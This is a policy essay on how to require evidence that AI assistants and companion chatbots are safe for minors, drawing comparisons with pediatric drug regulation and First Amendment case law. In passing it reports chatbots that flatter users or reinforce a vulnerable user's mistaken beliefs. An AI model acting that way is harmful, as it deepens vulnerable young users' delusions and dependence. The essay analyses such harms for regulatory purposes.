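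These figures are useful but hard to interpret. A detector with 99% specificity would flag about 1% of users even if none of them were suicidal, so OpenAI must have used a far more specific method or corrected for false alarms. Researchers need the error rates to judge how reliable the 0.15% figure is. Researchers also cannot tell from these figures how many of these people were suicidal before opening ChatGPT, or whether they were safer afterwards.

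Anthropic reported in June 2025 that 2.9% of conversations with Claude involved emotional support, personal advice or companionship. Anthropic allows only adults to use Claude, so this figure is weak evidence about adolescents. It also can't be compared with a percentage of users in a week, because it counts conversations.

### What California will require

California's first chatbot law, SB 243, requires operators of companion chatbots to report annually how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year, according to LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025). The reports, which begin on July 1, 2027, go to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention and must also describe the operators' protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts. The office will publish data from the reports.

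The number of referrals will be nearly impossible to interpret by itself, because the law limits the report to listed items that do not include the number of users, their ages or what happened to them. An operator whose referrals doubled may have gained users, made its detector more sensitive or begun to harm people. The hypothetical detector with 99% specificity would produce 10,890 referrals if 1,000 minors were in crisis. A poor detector that found nobody would produce zero referrals, which could look reassuring. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier draft of the law would have required operators to report how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. That number would have been more informative about the product.

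From July 1, 2027, Adam's Law will require a risk assessment before release and impose duties after an incident. If an operator determines that a minor faces a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must either notify a parent with a linked account or give the minor a direct way to reach a crisis helpline. It may not notify the parent if doing so would risk serious harm to the minor.

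If the operator has notified a parent, or knows that a minor has died or seriously self-harmed "based on the child user's conversations", it must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. It must also notify a parent, if practicable, if it has not already done so. An operator that only offers a helpline does not clearly have to preserve anything unless it learns of a death or serious self-harm, so it could lose evidence about many near misses. The later duty to notify a parent lacks the explicit exception for a dangerous home, although an operator might argue that notice is not practicable in that case.

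Teachers and other third parties will be able to report incidents to the operator, and the Attorney General must open a channel for consumer complaints by January 1, 2028, according to the text on GovBuddy. But the law does not require operators to tell the state about deaths or serious injuries they know of. Drug manufacturers must report serious, unexpected adverse events to the FDA within 15 days. If operators had a similar duty and also reported their number of users and hours of use, the complaints would be far more useful.

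### Monitoring and adolescents' privacy

Nearly every step in this procedure requires a person or software to read what teenagers write. Berkane and colleagues found that parents miss much of what their children do with AI, but they argue for more open conversation rather than more invasive monitoring. Some teenagers in their study said they confided in a chatbot because they had nobody else, and a teenager who expects her parents to read everything may stop confiding in it.

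This is a practical objection as well as a moral one. In the example of a million minors, all 1,000 in crisis write about it, and the detector finds 900. If a third of them kept quiet because they feared an alert to their parents, it would find only about 600. An operator that monitors more aggressively could therefore detect fewer minors in crisis.

Age checks can also drive users away. One user in the posts that Namvarpour and colleagues analysed stopped using a platform after it asked for a face scan, because they feared being identified or hacked. Adolescents who leave for this reason may move to a service with fewer protections.

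There is still a strong case for some monitoring, because without it an operator would not notice that its assistant was giving dangerous answers. The operator of the hypothetical assistant could scan conversations automatically and let trained staff read only the flagged passages. It would tell parents if their child might be in danger but would not send them the transcript, and it would give the outside team data with names removed. It should explain all this to students before their first conversation, in language a 13-year-old can understand.

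Records of self-harm need particular care. Three years of preserved conversations may help a family learn what happened, but a leak could badly hurt thousands of adolescents, including some whom the detector flagged by mistake. The operator should store these records separately from its other data and, if the law allows, delete false alarms once a reviewer has cleared them. It should never use any of these records to make the assistant more engaging.

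## Getting companies to produce the evidence

Operators could carry out all the trials and monitoring described so far, but hardly any law requires them to, and even Adam's Law does not require a trial with minors. Drug companies had similar freedom until the 1990s, and they usually left children out of their trials. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe then tried requests, rewards and legal requirements, and researchers have since measured how well these worked.

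### Why companies left children out

Children are a small market for most medicines. *Economic Return of Clinical Trials Performed Under the Pediatric Exclusivity Program* (Li, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2007) says that pediatric trials usually cost more per patient than adult ones. The company may also have to develop a liquid or a chewable tablet, and a trial can reduce sales to adults if it reveals a previously unknown harm. Doctors already prescribe the adult drug to children off-label, so even without a trial the company earns much of what it could expect to earn from them.

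The first two obstacles are weaker for AI assistants. Most American adolescents already use chatbots, and an operator can recruit hundreds of them through a few schools. The cost of a trial still matters to a small company, though it would be negligible for one the size of OpenAI. If the trial of the hypothetical homework assistant cost $1,000 for each of its roughly 1,040 students, the total would be about $1 million, or a tenth of the $10 million that the operator might earn in its first year.

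The other two obstacles are at least as serious for AI. Adolescents do not need a prescription to open an app, so an operator gains young users without producing any evidence about them. And if an operator's own study found that voice made students lonelier, the study could become the main evidence against it in a lawsuit, whereas an operator that never studied the question could truthfully say that it did not know.

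Operators also face a free-rider problem, which patents partly solve for drug companies. If one operator pays for a trial and finds that shorter conversations are better for 13-year-olds, its competitors can make the same change without paying for a trial.

### From requests to requirements

At first, the FDA did not require drug companies to run new studies in children. A 1994 rule told manufacturers to check whether existing data could support information for children on the label. According to BIO, a trade association for biotechnology companies, a manufacturer without enough data only had to state that "safety and effectiveness in pediatric patients have not been established". Few companies began new studies. An earlier labeling rule had failed in the same way because, according to the National Academies, it offered companies no reward for doing studies and no penalty for not doing them.

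In 1997 Congress introduced a reward called pediatric exclusivity. If a company completes the pediatric studies that the FDA has requested in writing, the agency keeps generic copies of the drug off the market for another six months. The company may decline the request, but if it does the studies, it gets the six months whatever they find. This is sensible because a reward for good results would encourage companies to design trials that were almost certain to succeed.

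*Recent developments and strategies in pediatric pharmacology research in the USA* reports that by May 2008, companies had conducted more than 300 studies under the program, which led to 148 label changes. But six more months without competition are worth nothing to a company whose drug already has generic competitors. So when Congress renewed the reward in the Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act of 2002, it also arranged for government contracts to study older drugs, according to *Pharmaceutical research in paediatric populations and the new EU Paediatric Legislation* (Auby, 2008).

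Meanwhile, the FDA's Pediatric Rule of 1998 had by default required companies to study every new drug in children. An association of doctors and two groups opposed to heavy regulation sued, and in October 2002 a federal judge, Henry Kennedy, struck the rule down because Congress had never given the agency that power. "The issue here is not the rule's wisdom," he wrote, according to CancerNetwork's *Federal Court Invalidates FDA's Pediatric Rule*. Congress granted the power in the Pediatric Research Equity Act (PREA) of 2003. PREA covers new drugs and new uses, doses and forms of old ones, but exempts most drugs for rare diseases. The FDA often lets companies finish their pediatric studies after the drug has gone on sale to adults.

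The European Union went further in 2007 by requiring companies to submit a pediatric plan once they have studied how adults' bodies handle a drug, usually years before they apply for approval. Without an agreed plan or a waiver, the European Medicines Agency will not process the application for adults. A pediatric committee can waive the requirement for diseases that children do not get, such as Alzheimer's, and can defer studies until adult results are available. A company that completes its plan can get a six-month patent extension.

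Rules of this kind seem to matter most for drugs that companies sell mainly to adults. *FDA Approval of Orphan Drug Indications for Pediatric Patients, 2011-2023* (Kakkilaya, Shahzad and Bourgeois, 2024) examined 918 approved uses of new drugs, a quarter of which included minors. Of the pediatric approvals for common diseases, 85% came through one of the FDA's pediatric programs, compared with 43% for rare diseases. Many rare diseases begin in childhood, so a company that wants to sell a drug for one has to study children anyway. Companies might have sought some of the approvals for common diseases without a program, so the 85% may overstate what the programs achieved.

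### What six months of exclusivity is worth

Li and colleagues compared the cost of the studies with the value of the extension for nine drugs. The median case was a drug for type 2 diabetes, with US sales of about $1.45 billion a year after discounts.

- Six months of sales would bring in $727 million.
- Half of that would pay for production, marketing and distribution, leaving $363 million.
- Tax at 30% would leave $254 million.
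- The extension was still 7.7 years away, so with a discount rate of 8% a year it was worth $140 million at the time of the calculation.

The company ran one trial with 195 patients aged 8 to 17, which cost $8.8 million, or $6.2 million after tax. The company gained about $134 million, almost 22 times the after-tax cost. The trial did not provide enough evidence to recommend the drug for children.

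This calculation probably overstates the gain because it credits the extension with every sale in those six months, and the company would have kept some customers without it. *Pediatric Exclusivity Revenues for Cancer Drugs* (Sarpatwari, Bendicksen and colleagues, 2024) assumes that generics take 55% of a drug's sales in their first six months. With that assumption, the net gain on the diabetes drug falls to $71 million, still more than 11 times the cost.

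Most drugs earn much less. The median drug that companies submitted for exclusivity between 2002 and 2004 had annual sales of $181 million. For that drug, an extension three and a half years away would be worth about $22 million by Li and colleagues' method, or $12 million if generics would have taken 55% of sales. The studies' median after-tax cost was about $10 million, so the company might barely break even. One of the nine drugs, an antibiotic, lost its maker $8.9 million, although its studies led to approval for infants.

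The size of the reward therefore depends on how much adults spend on a drug, not on how badly doctors need evidence about children. Sarpatwari and colleagues found that trials of four cancer drugs cost an average of $39 million per drug and the extensions brought in an average of $309 million, but only one of the four drugs gained approval for children. Patients and insurers pay for these rewards through six more months of high prices. *Do the Rewards of Pediatric Exclusivity Outweigh the Benefits?* (Brennan, 2018) describes a study of 54 drugs whose researchers suggested two cheaper alternatives: direct government funding of trials, or a fixed payment for each completed study.

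Congress has also created a reward that does not depend on the drug's sales. A company that develops a treatment for a rare pediatric disease can earn a voucher for faster FDA review of another drug, and can sell the voucher. The FDA has awarded 63 vouchers since 2012, and Congress has renewed the program until September 2029, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA’s rare pediatric disease voucher program revived by 2026 government funding bill* (2026).

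### What happened to studies promised after approval

The best evidence on PREA comes from *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA*, in which Rylee McGonigle and colleagues followed new drugs approved from 2011 to 2023. The FDA required pediatric studies for about a third of them. The researchers excluded drugs that companies had discontinued, which left 166 drugs and 338 required studies.

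Companies were due to finish 222 of these studies by the end of 2024. They finished 24.3% by the original deadline and 55.0% in total. More than half of the studies got extensions, which averaged 2.9 years. The table shows the researchers' estimates of how far companies fell behind.

| | 5 years after approval | 10 years after approval |
|---|---|---|
| Studies due by their original dates | 44.4% | 92.0% |
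| Studies completed | 24.8% | 59.5% |
| Drugs due to have all their studies completed | 30.7% | 90.4% |
| Drugs with new pediatric information on the label | 14.9% | 52.8% |

Companies were more likely to finish the easier studies. They completed 71% of the studies that mainly measured how children's bodies handle a drug, but only 47% of the studies that tested whether the drug worked.

Labels took an average of 8.3 years to record a lack of safety or benefit, compared with 5.7 years to record a pediatric approval, but the first figure comes from only seven drugs. Both averages also leave out drugs whose labels had not changed by the end of 2024, so the typical wait will be longer. Companies have little reason to report bad news quickly, but failed trials may also take longer, and the public data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

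Some of the delay is nobody's fault, because few children may have a particular disease and several companies may be trying to recruit the same ones. But approval also makes a trial harder to run. Once doctors can prescribe the drug off-label, parents have less reason to enter their child in a trial where the child might get a placebo.

Enforcement has been weak too. The FDA grants about 70% of requests for more time, and its public explanations are as vague as "delays involving study participants, sites, and/or management". It can send a formal letter only after the final deadline has passed, even if it has known for years that a study was behind schedule. Until 2026, it could not fine a company for missing a deadline.

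In *The Dark Side of PREA*, Karst (2026) explains that a law signed on February 3, 2026 allows penalties when a company's required pediatric studies are missing. The FDA must first send the company a letter, give it 45 days to answer and conclude that it did not make a diligent effort. The agency still cannot withdraw a drug's approval over missing pediatric studies. Karst, a lawyer who has followed these rules since the 1990s, objects that the studies can make a profitable drug unprofitable. He also describes a possible loophole. Generic drugs are exempt from PREA, so a company might win approval for a generic copy of its own drug, give up the original approval and sell the copy under the old brand name. He knows of no such copy that the FDA has approved.

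A legislature should be wary of letting an operator release an assistant to minors now in exchange for a trial later. If the trial took as long as a pediatric drug approval, a student who was 13 at the release would be almost 19 when the results came out, and the operator would probably have replaced the model several times. An assistant's trial should take months rather than years, so the operator has less excuse to postpone it. The trial would also be easier to run before release, when the comparison group can't yet download the assistant.

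### When a required study is not worth doing

Rose and Kummer make the opposite complaint, that regulators order too many studies. They argue that European regulators confuse a legal age limit with a medical one. A 17-year-old's body handles most drugs much as an adult's does, yet the EU's pediatric rules apply until age 18. Klaus Rose runs a consultancy on pediatric drug development, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but his main example is persuasive.

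In 2008 the European Medicines Agency decided that there were enough adolescents with melanoma to justify separate trials. Rose and Kummer estimate that only about a tenth of the patients the agency counted could have joined them. The agency had relied on American statistics for ages 15 to 19, although people of 18 and 19 are adults under EU law, and surgeons remove about three-quarters of melanomas in young patients before the cancer spreads. Rose and Kummer call the results "ghost studies", which companies start to satisfy the regulator and later abandon for lack of patients. They would let adolescents with melanoma join adult trials instead.

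Records from a children's hospital in Paris offer some support. Arnadottir and colleagues found that the hospital opened 12.6 trials per year before the EU regulation and 19.0 per year afterwards. The share of completed trials that had enrolled no patients there rose from 8% to 24%. However, the later trials more often spread their patients over many hospitals. The share that planned to enrol ten or fewer patients at the Paris hospital doubled to 81%, and a trial can easily miss such a small target at one hospital and still succeed overall.

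The strongest reply to Rose and Kummer is that pediatric studies often contradict doctors' assumptions. Li and colleagues report that 20 of the 59 products studied for exclusivity between 2002 and 2004 needed a new dose, new safety information or a statement that they did not work in children. Physical maturity is also an unreliable guide to the effects of drugs that act on the mind. The trials that revealed suicidal thinking in minors on antidepressants included many adolescents, and most of the data came from studies companies had done to earn exclusivity. But the risk of suicide attempts was also higher in adults under 25, so Rose and Kummer are right that nothing medically important happens at 18. The E11A guideline now recommends a solution much like theirs where adults and adolescents are similar enough.

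The objection is weaker for chatbots, because many adolescents use them, and adolescents differ from adults mainly in judgment and social experience. Regulators could still order useless studies, for example by making 20 operators each test the same break reminder when one good trial would answer the question for all of them.

### AI medical devices for children

Software that helps doctors read scans or detect seizures already goes through FDA review, but companies have mostly left children out of it. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) examined 952 entries in the FDA's list of AI devices. Only 42 (4.4%) had labels that specifically covered patients under 18, and five products were exclusively for children. Nearly 60% of the labels did not mention age.

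Unlike drug labels, device labels do not have to include information about children. A doctor may therefore use a device on a child without knowing whether it works. Baylor College of Medicine's *Beyond the label* gives the example of an AI tool for evaluating thyroid lumps that was developed on adults. Its specificity in children was only 36%, so it raised a false alarm for nearly two-thirds of those whose lumps were harmless.

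The FDA took a median of 162 days to review the 42 pediatric devices and 134 days to review the others. Six of the pediatric entries (14.3%) listed a registered clinical trial, compared with 2.2% of the rest, so reviewers may be asking for more evidence when a company names children on the label. The difference in review times was barely statistically significant, though, and may partly reflect the kinds of device in each group. Radiology software, which the FDA reviews relatively quickly, made up three-quarters of all devices but less than half of the pediatric ones.

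A company may get a faster review if its label is vague about age. Another 102 devices had labels that covered all ages in general terms. None of them listed a trial, and their median review took only 107 days. Most were radiology products, which may explain the speed, but a company that noticed the pattern would be unlikely to volunteer to test its device on children.

*Beyond the label*, a paper by pediatric specialists, recommends that labels state whether a device is intended for children and whether its maker tested it on them. It warns that without help with the costs, companies will simply print "not indicated for pediatric use". The 1994 drug rule had much the same result, and an operator can do the same by writing "18+" in its terms of use. The paper proposes simpler testing requirements, smaller samples and financial incentives. The incentives make sense, but smaller samples would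 make it harder to detect harm, so a regulator should accept them only where it can already answer most of the question with evidence from adults.

A broad definition of "pediatric" can also make the evidence look better than it is. For medical devices, the FDA counts patients as pediatric until their 22nd birthday. Zapotoczny, Snitman and colleagues (2025), in *Describing Inconsistencies in Pediatric Labeling of Medical Devices*, found that half of 101 high-risk devices in the FDA's reports on pediatric devices were for patients aged 18 and older. A rule for AI assistants should state the ages a trial must cover, or operators will meet it by testing first-year college students.

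### What might work for AI assistants

Pediatric exclusivity has no good counterpart for AI. Operators do not depend on patents the way drug companies do, and a law that barred competitors from serving teenagers for six months might keep out a safer product. A government could instead pay a fixed sum for each completed trial, whatever the result. To stop operators from running the smallest trial that qualifies, the government would have to specify the number of students, their ages and the endpoints in advance, as the FDA does in its written requests.

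**A plan for minors before adult release.** A law modelled on the EU's rules for children's medicines would forbid an operator to release an assistant to adults until it had agreed on a plan for studying minors. The law would provide no funding, but operators would pay for the studies because the adult market is so valuable. They could evade the law by declaring their products unsuitable for minors and asking for a waiver. European regulators can safely grant one for an Alzheimer's drug, which minors don't need, but adolescents use assistants intended for adults. The waiver should therefore depend on actual use, and could lapse if, for example, an independent survey found that more than 2% of users were under 18. The main drawback is that no regulator approves general assistants for adults, so a legislature would have to create an approval system first. The requirement might also delay products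 that adults need.

**School purchasing rules.** School districts could agree to buy only assistants that have raised scores in an independent trial. Their purchases would then pay for the evidence, since a contract for 100,000 students at $10 each would bring in $1 million, roughly the cost of the invented assistant's trial. Unlike exclusivity, this reward would grow with the number of minors who use the product. An operator could try to satisfy the districts with a pilot in a few enthusiastic classes, or with figures for completed exercises. Districts should therefore insist on a test that students take without the assistant, and on results for every student who was offered it. These rules would not affect companion chatbots, which schools do not buy.

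**Liability cap.** Operators would have less to fear from their own research if a law capped the damages for harms they had properly tested for and disclosed. The cap would reward testing by lowering legal costs, but part of that saving would come from injured families receiving less in damages, so operators should have to finance a compensation fund. The easiest way to abuse the cap would be to run a trial too small to detect a serious harm and then claim protection from lawsuits over it. The cap should therefore apply only if the trial was large enough to rule out a harm of a size the regulator had set beforehand. It should end when the operator materially changes the product, and it should never cover a harm the operator knew about and concealed.

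**Shared test facilities.** A public facility could keep a bank of unpublished scenarios, employ clinicians to score the answers and maintain a list of schools willing to take part in trials. This would cover the costs that burden small operators most, and might make their audit exemption unnecessary. Cancer research has a precedent in the Children's Oncology Group, a non-profit network with federal support, which ran nine of the 12 trials behind the four exclusivity awards that Sarpatwari and colleagues studied.

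Operators could exploit such a facility by resubmitting a product until it passed. Suppose the standard is 3,000 independent conversations about suicide without a dangerous answer. An assistant that gives a dangerous answer in 0.1% of them has only about a 5% chance of passing. If its operator submits it unchanged ten times, with new scenarios each time, the chance that it passes at least once rises to about 40%. The facility should publish every attempt and require a larger test after each failure.

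**Deadlines with automatic suspension.** Experience with PREA suggests that a deadline needs a consequence that takes effect unless someone acts to stop it. This would not pay for any research, but it would give companies a reason not to delay. For example, a regulator might let the operator of the homework assistant offer memory to students aged 16 and 17 for one school year while it completes a trial. If the operator missed a June 30 deadline for submitting the results, it would have to switch memory off for those students until it submitted them. Suspending only the untested feature is better than suspending the whole assistant, because students would keep their tutor and the regulator would face less pressure to give in.

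The operator could still submit a poor study on the last day, so only results from a study that followed the agreed protocol should meet the deadline. The operator might also relaunch the same assistant under a new name, much as Karst imagines a drug company selling a copy of its own drug. The suspension should cover any product from the same operator that offers minors essentially the same feature. An operator with a good reason for delay, such as a school closure, could ask an independent panel for more time, and the panel should publish the reasons for its decision.

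## Where the comparison with medicines fails

Legislators wrote drug law for products that come in measured doses and are the same for every patient. AI assistants have no measured dose and vary from one user to the next, so a regulator that copied the rules for medicines would require too much evidence on some points and too little on others.

### No fixed purpose and no dose

The FDA approves a drug for a particular condition, but a student can ask an assistant about anything. A trial showing that a homework assistant teaches algebra is little evidence of how well it teaches history and no evidence of how well it advises on contraception. No operator could run a trial for every subject. A regulator therefore needs more safety evidence than it would for a drug, covering many uses, as well as records of how minors use the product.

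American law on medical devices already allows the FDA to look beyond a company's stated purpose for a product. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue that the FDA can also consider the product's design and what the company knows about how customers use it. The FDA had not acted on that reading when they wrote, and the reading could make many general assistants medical devices. But the principle suits products for minors, who may use a homework tool for comfort however it is advertised.

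Assistants also have no dose. Once doctors knew how slowly newborns clear chloramphenicol, they could prevent gray baby syndrome by giving less of it. Time spent with an assistant is a poor measure of dose, because one student may spend half an hour on quadratic equations while another spends it describing her parents' divorce to a chatbot she regards as her closest friend. A time limit could even do harm if it cut off a student in distress before the assistant had told her where to get help.

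A time limit might protect sleep, so ITIF goes too far in advising legislators not to regulate time limits at all, though it points out that a feature that is harmful for one child may be valuable for another. But there seems to be no trial showing that the two-hour daily limit in Adam's Law is safer than a three-hour one. Researchers should record what students talk about, how personal it is and at what time of day, and should randomly vary the assistant's memory and personality as well as the minutes of use.

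### Nobody checks whether the product suits the child

A student who downloads an AI assistant does so without the checks that a doctor and a pharmacist can provide for medicines. A doctor who prescribes an antidepressant to a 15-year-old can ask about earlier suicide attempts and arrange to see her again, and a pharmacist may notice a dangerous combination of drugs.

Medicines sold without a prescription are the better comparison. Before the FDA lets a company sell a prescription drug over the counter, it usually wants studies of whether customers understand the label, whether people who should avoid the drug do so, and how people use it at home. An operator could run similar studies, for example by showing its sign-up page to 200 eleven-year-olds and counting how many continue past a notice that the product is for ages 13 and over.

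The lack of a prescriber also affects who should take part in trials. Researchers testing the Woebot chatbot excluded adolescents who had recently attempted suicide. That is reasonable for a product that a clinic hands out, because the clinic can withhold it from similar patients later. The operator of a general assistant can't do this, so it needs more evidence about vulnerable users than a drug company does, from trials with clinicians on call.

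### Users change the product and each other

Every aspirin tablet in a bottle is the same, but an assistant with memory answers differently depending on its earlier conversations with the user. Researchers from Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London, quoted in the California Assembly committee's analysis of Adam's Law, describe a possible "echo chamber of one", in which a chatbot agrees with a vulnerable user's mistaken belief, the user becomes more convinced, and the chatbot adapts its next answers to the stronger belief. This is a proposed mechanism, not a measured rate of harm, but a test on new accounts could not detect it.

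Some companion apps also let users choose a chatbot's personality. If an app had ten settings with four options each, users could create more than a million personalities (4^10). An operator cannot test them all, so it needs a different kind of test that uses accounts with months of simulated history and unusual settings. Offering minors only a few settings can make this easier.

An assistant may affect students who never use it. Suppose each student with a companion chatbot cancels two hours a week with a classmate, who loses the same two hours. If a trial randomly gives the chatbot to half the class, students who have it lose an average of three hours a week, two that they cancelled and one that a classmate cancelled. Students without it lose an average of one hour. The trial would show a difference of two hours, but students would lose an average of four if the whole class had the chatbot.

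Vaccine researchers have a similar problem, because vaccinated people protect their neighbours. They sometimes assign whole communities to one group or the other. Researchers studying an assistant could assign whole schools, but this is expensive. If each school contributed 100 students and the intraclass correlation were 0.05, detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 2,330 students per group, compared with 392 if students were assigned individually. A regulator should require this larger trial for effects on friendship, but not for every change in how an assistant explains fractions.

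### No blood level to compare

Extrapolating a drug's effects from adults to children works best when researchers can find a dose that gives children the same blood level that helped adults. Chatbots have no equivalent measure. A 14-year-old and a 40-year-old can read the same sentence, but no laboratory test shows whether it will affect them the same way.

Some medicines share this weakness. Researchers could measure antidepressants in the blood, yet the adult trials that the FDA's advisers discussed in 1991 did not reveal the risk to minors. AI assistants are more comparable to psychiatric medicines than to antibiotics. A regulator should therefore require more direct evidence from minors about an assistant's effects on mood, dependence and learning than it would for an antibiotic that works the same way at every age.

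### What is easier to test in software

Operators also have some large advantages over drug companies. At five cents each, 300,000 simulated conversations would cost $15,000, while the trial of the invented homework assistant might cost about $1 million. A tester can also send the same 3,000 messages to an old and a new version and compare the answers one by one, whereas a drug trial can't give a child the drug and the placebo at the same moment.

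An operator can also record every exchange, while drug researchers often have to trust patients to say whether they took their tablets. The records show what the assistant told each student, but not what the student did next. And an operator can withdraw a faulty version within hours. According to the committee's analysis, 42 state attorneys general urged AI companies in December 2025 to adopt proven recall procedures for chatbots that the companies cannot stop from giving flattering or delusional answers.

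These advantages justify requiring less pre-release evidence from minors about faults that testers can see in the replies and the operator can quickly correct, such as errors in algebra. They do not reduce the evidence needed about slow harms, because restoring an earlier version of the assistant will not bring back a student's lost friendship or a missed year of practice at writing essays.

### Whether a chatbot's output is protected speech

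The US government can forbid a company to sell a medicine until the company has shown that the medicine is safe and effective. It may not be able to do the same with an AI assistant, because the First Amendment restricts its power to limit speech, and a chatbot's output may count as speech.

Garcia v. Character Technologies, the case about Sewell Setzer's death, produced the best-known ruling. The company compared its chatbots with the computer-controlled characters in video games, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). The company also cited earlier lawsuits that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on the game Dungeons & Dragons. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared" at that stage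 to rule that the chatbots' output was speech. She wrote that the company had listed similar media without explaining why words that a language model strings together are speech. She let the design-defect claims proceed.

Conway left open whether AI chat is speech, but many people have read more into her order. The headline of Courthouse News' *Florida judge rules AI chatbots not protected by First Amendment* (2025) is too strong, and so is the statement by Garcia's lawyer that a court had for the first time ruled that AI chat is not speech. Because the parties settled, no appeals court reviewed the order, and other courts do not have to follow it.

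Free-speech groups think she was wrong. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls her analysis cursory, and TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that tragic facts are no reason to abandon principles that have protected other disturbing speech. EFF, a digital rights group, makes the best argument, warning that without any protection the government could ban chatbots that criticise it.

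The staff of the California Assembly committee take the opposite view. They quote the law professor Cass Sunstein, who compares AI with a toaster, which has no First Amendment rights, though he accepts that restrictions on AI might violate people's rights. They also rely on a 2024 opinion by Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who suggested that First Amendment protection may weaken as a system makes more of its own decisions, because its output then has less to do with any person's choice to express something.

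That concession is important because the Constitution protects readers too. Dobson Santiago's *The Listener's First Amendment* cites a 1965 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to ask the post office before it would deliver foreign communist propaganda. The Court did so even though the foreign governments that sent the propaganda might have had no First Amendment rights. By the same reasoning, a student who wants a chatbot's explanation of abortion law has an interest in receiving it whether or not the chatbot has rights. This argument seems more convincing than one that depends on whether a language model is a speaker.

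Even if chatbot output is protected speech, some rules about chatbots would be constitutional. Dobson Santiago would let courts regulate how a product works while protecting the ideas it conveys. A federal court drew a similar line when it allowed a suit against Omegle, which had randomly paired minors with adults, because the alleged defect was the pairing. For the homework assistant, a rule about memory or alerts to parents would regulate design, while a rule against particular opinions would regulate content. But a ban on telling a lonely student "I'll always be here for you" would regulate both. Dobson Santiago admits that the distinction is hardest to apply in the most important cases.

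Other cases have not settled the matter either. Two days before Garcia, a Georgia court ruled against a radio host who had sued OpenAI because ChatGPT falsely described him as an embezzler. The court applied ordinary defamation law, including a test that the First Amendment requires for public figures. In July 2026 a judge let the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google go ahead, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Companies can be liable for speech, so First Amendment protection for a chatbot's output would not make the company behind it immune.

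OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, the company argues that ChatGPT is not a product. A victim's widow argues that the First Amendment does not protect the company, Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports.

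### How courts have treated limits on minors' access

The Supreme Court gives states the most freedom to restrict what minors can see when the material is sexual. In 1968 it let New York ban selling minors sexual magazines that adults could legally buy, and in June 2025 it upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check visitors' ages.

In Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. California had to show that the games caused harm, but the Court found that the state's studies showed at best a correlation between exposure to violent games and very small effects, no larger than those of cartoons. Much of the evidence about chatbots and loneliness is also only correlational.

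Even proof of harm may not be enough to uphold a restriction. Bloomberg Law's *Louisiana Social Media Age Gate Law Hit by Permanent Injunction* (2025) reports that a federal judge permanently blocked Louisiana's age checks and limits on minors' social media accounts in December 2025. He held that the law burdened too much speech even if social media did harm minors. AEI, a think tank, concludes from a similar ruling on an Arkansas law that targeting harmful results does not by itself make a law neutral about content.

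Courts have also provisionally blocked milder measures. A Virginia law would have limited under-16s to an hour a day on each social media platform unless a parent changed the limit. A judge blocked it in February 2026 (DLA Piper's *Virginia's social media time-limit law for minors blocked* (2026)). NetChoice, the industry group that sued, argued that the limit would also cut minors off from educational material and discussion of current events (Syracuse Law Review's *Court Hits Pause on Virginia's Social Media Restrictions for Minors*). Another judge blocked Colorado's requirement that platforms warn minors about social media's effects on their health (Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025)).

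States have won some of the more recent cases. In June 2026, a Nebraska judge blocked age checks and parental consent but allowed a requirement for a dashboard that lets parents monitor a minor's account, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026). The same month, a federal appeals court sided with Ohio over its limits on minors' social media use. Masnick and Gellis, who write for the technology site Techdirt, criticize that ruling and blame it on a moral panic.

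In August a California judge refused to block a law that bars platforms from showing minors personalised feeds without a parent's consent. According to *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026), the judge reasoned that such a feed is a "mirror" of users' own interests. An assistant's memory is arguably a mirror too, so the same reasoning might help a state defend limits on that memory. But unlike a feed, which sorts other people's posts, an assistant composes its own answers.

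### What this means for prior approval

Courts are especially suspicious of rules that require people to get permission before they speak. American states once had boards that licensed films. The Supreme Court held in 1915 that films were a business and not protected speech, but it reversed itself in 1952, so it would be risky to build a system on the assumption that chatbots will stay unprotected. In 1965 the Court ruled that a film board must decide quickly, go to court if it wants to ban a film, and prove that the film is unprotected. Under drug law, by contrast, the company has to prove its case and can wait many months for an answer.

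Vague standards are also a problem. In 1968 the US Supreme Court struck down a Dallas ordinance that had a board classify films as unsuitable for under-16s, because the ordinance's criteria were too vague. The Future of Life Institute's model bill, which would require a certificate before release, could face the same objection if the state agency wrote vague standards on mental health or age-appropriate design.

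Even a rule about suicide needs careful wording. In 2014 the Minnesota Supreme Court heard the case of a man who had urged strangers online to kill themselves. It held that the state could punish him for assisting a suicide, but not merely for encouraging or advising one. A regulator's limit on how often an assistant gives instructions for self-harm would therefore be more likely to survive a legal challenge than a limit on everything a clinician might consider unhelpful.

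Adam's Law avoids the main difficulty because an operator does not need permission to release its chatbot, but its default time limits and risk assessments are still weak points. The time limits resemble Virginia's. The risk assessments resemble part of an earlier California law that made companies report on whether websites that children use could expose them to harmful material. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that this duty probably violated the First Amendment, and a judge blocked the law again the next year, according to Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice Wins Order Blocking California Website Safety Law* (2025). California could reply that the assessments in Adam's Law cover injuries from operators' own products rather than from other people's posts.

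The legal difference therefore calls for more evidence, some of which the state must provide. Suppose a legislature wants to ban memory in AI assistants for minors. A trial comparing full memory, memory limited to schoolwork, and no memory would help. If students with limited memory did as well as those with none, a complete ban would be hard to defend. If they did worse, the state would have evidence of harm and a reason to reject the milder rule.

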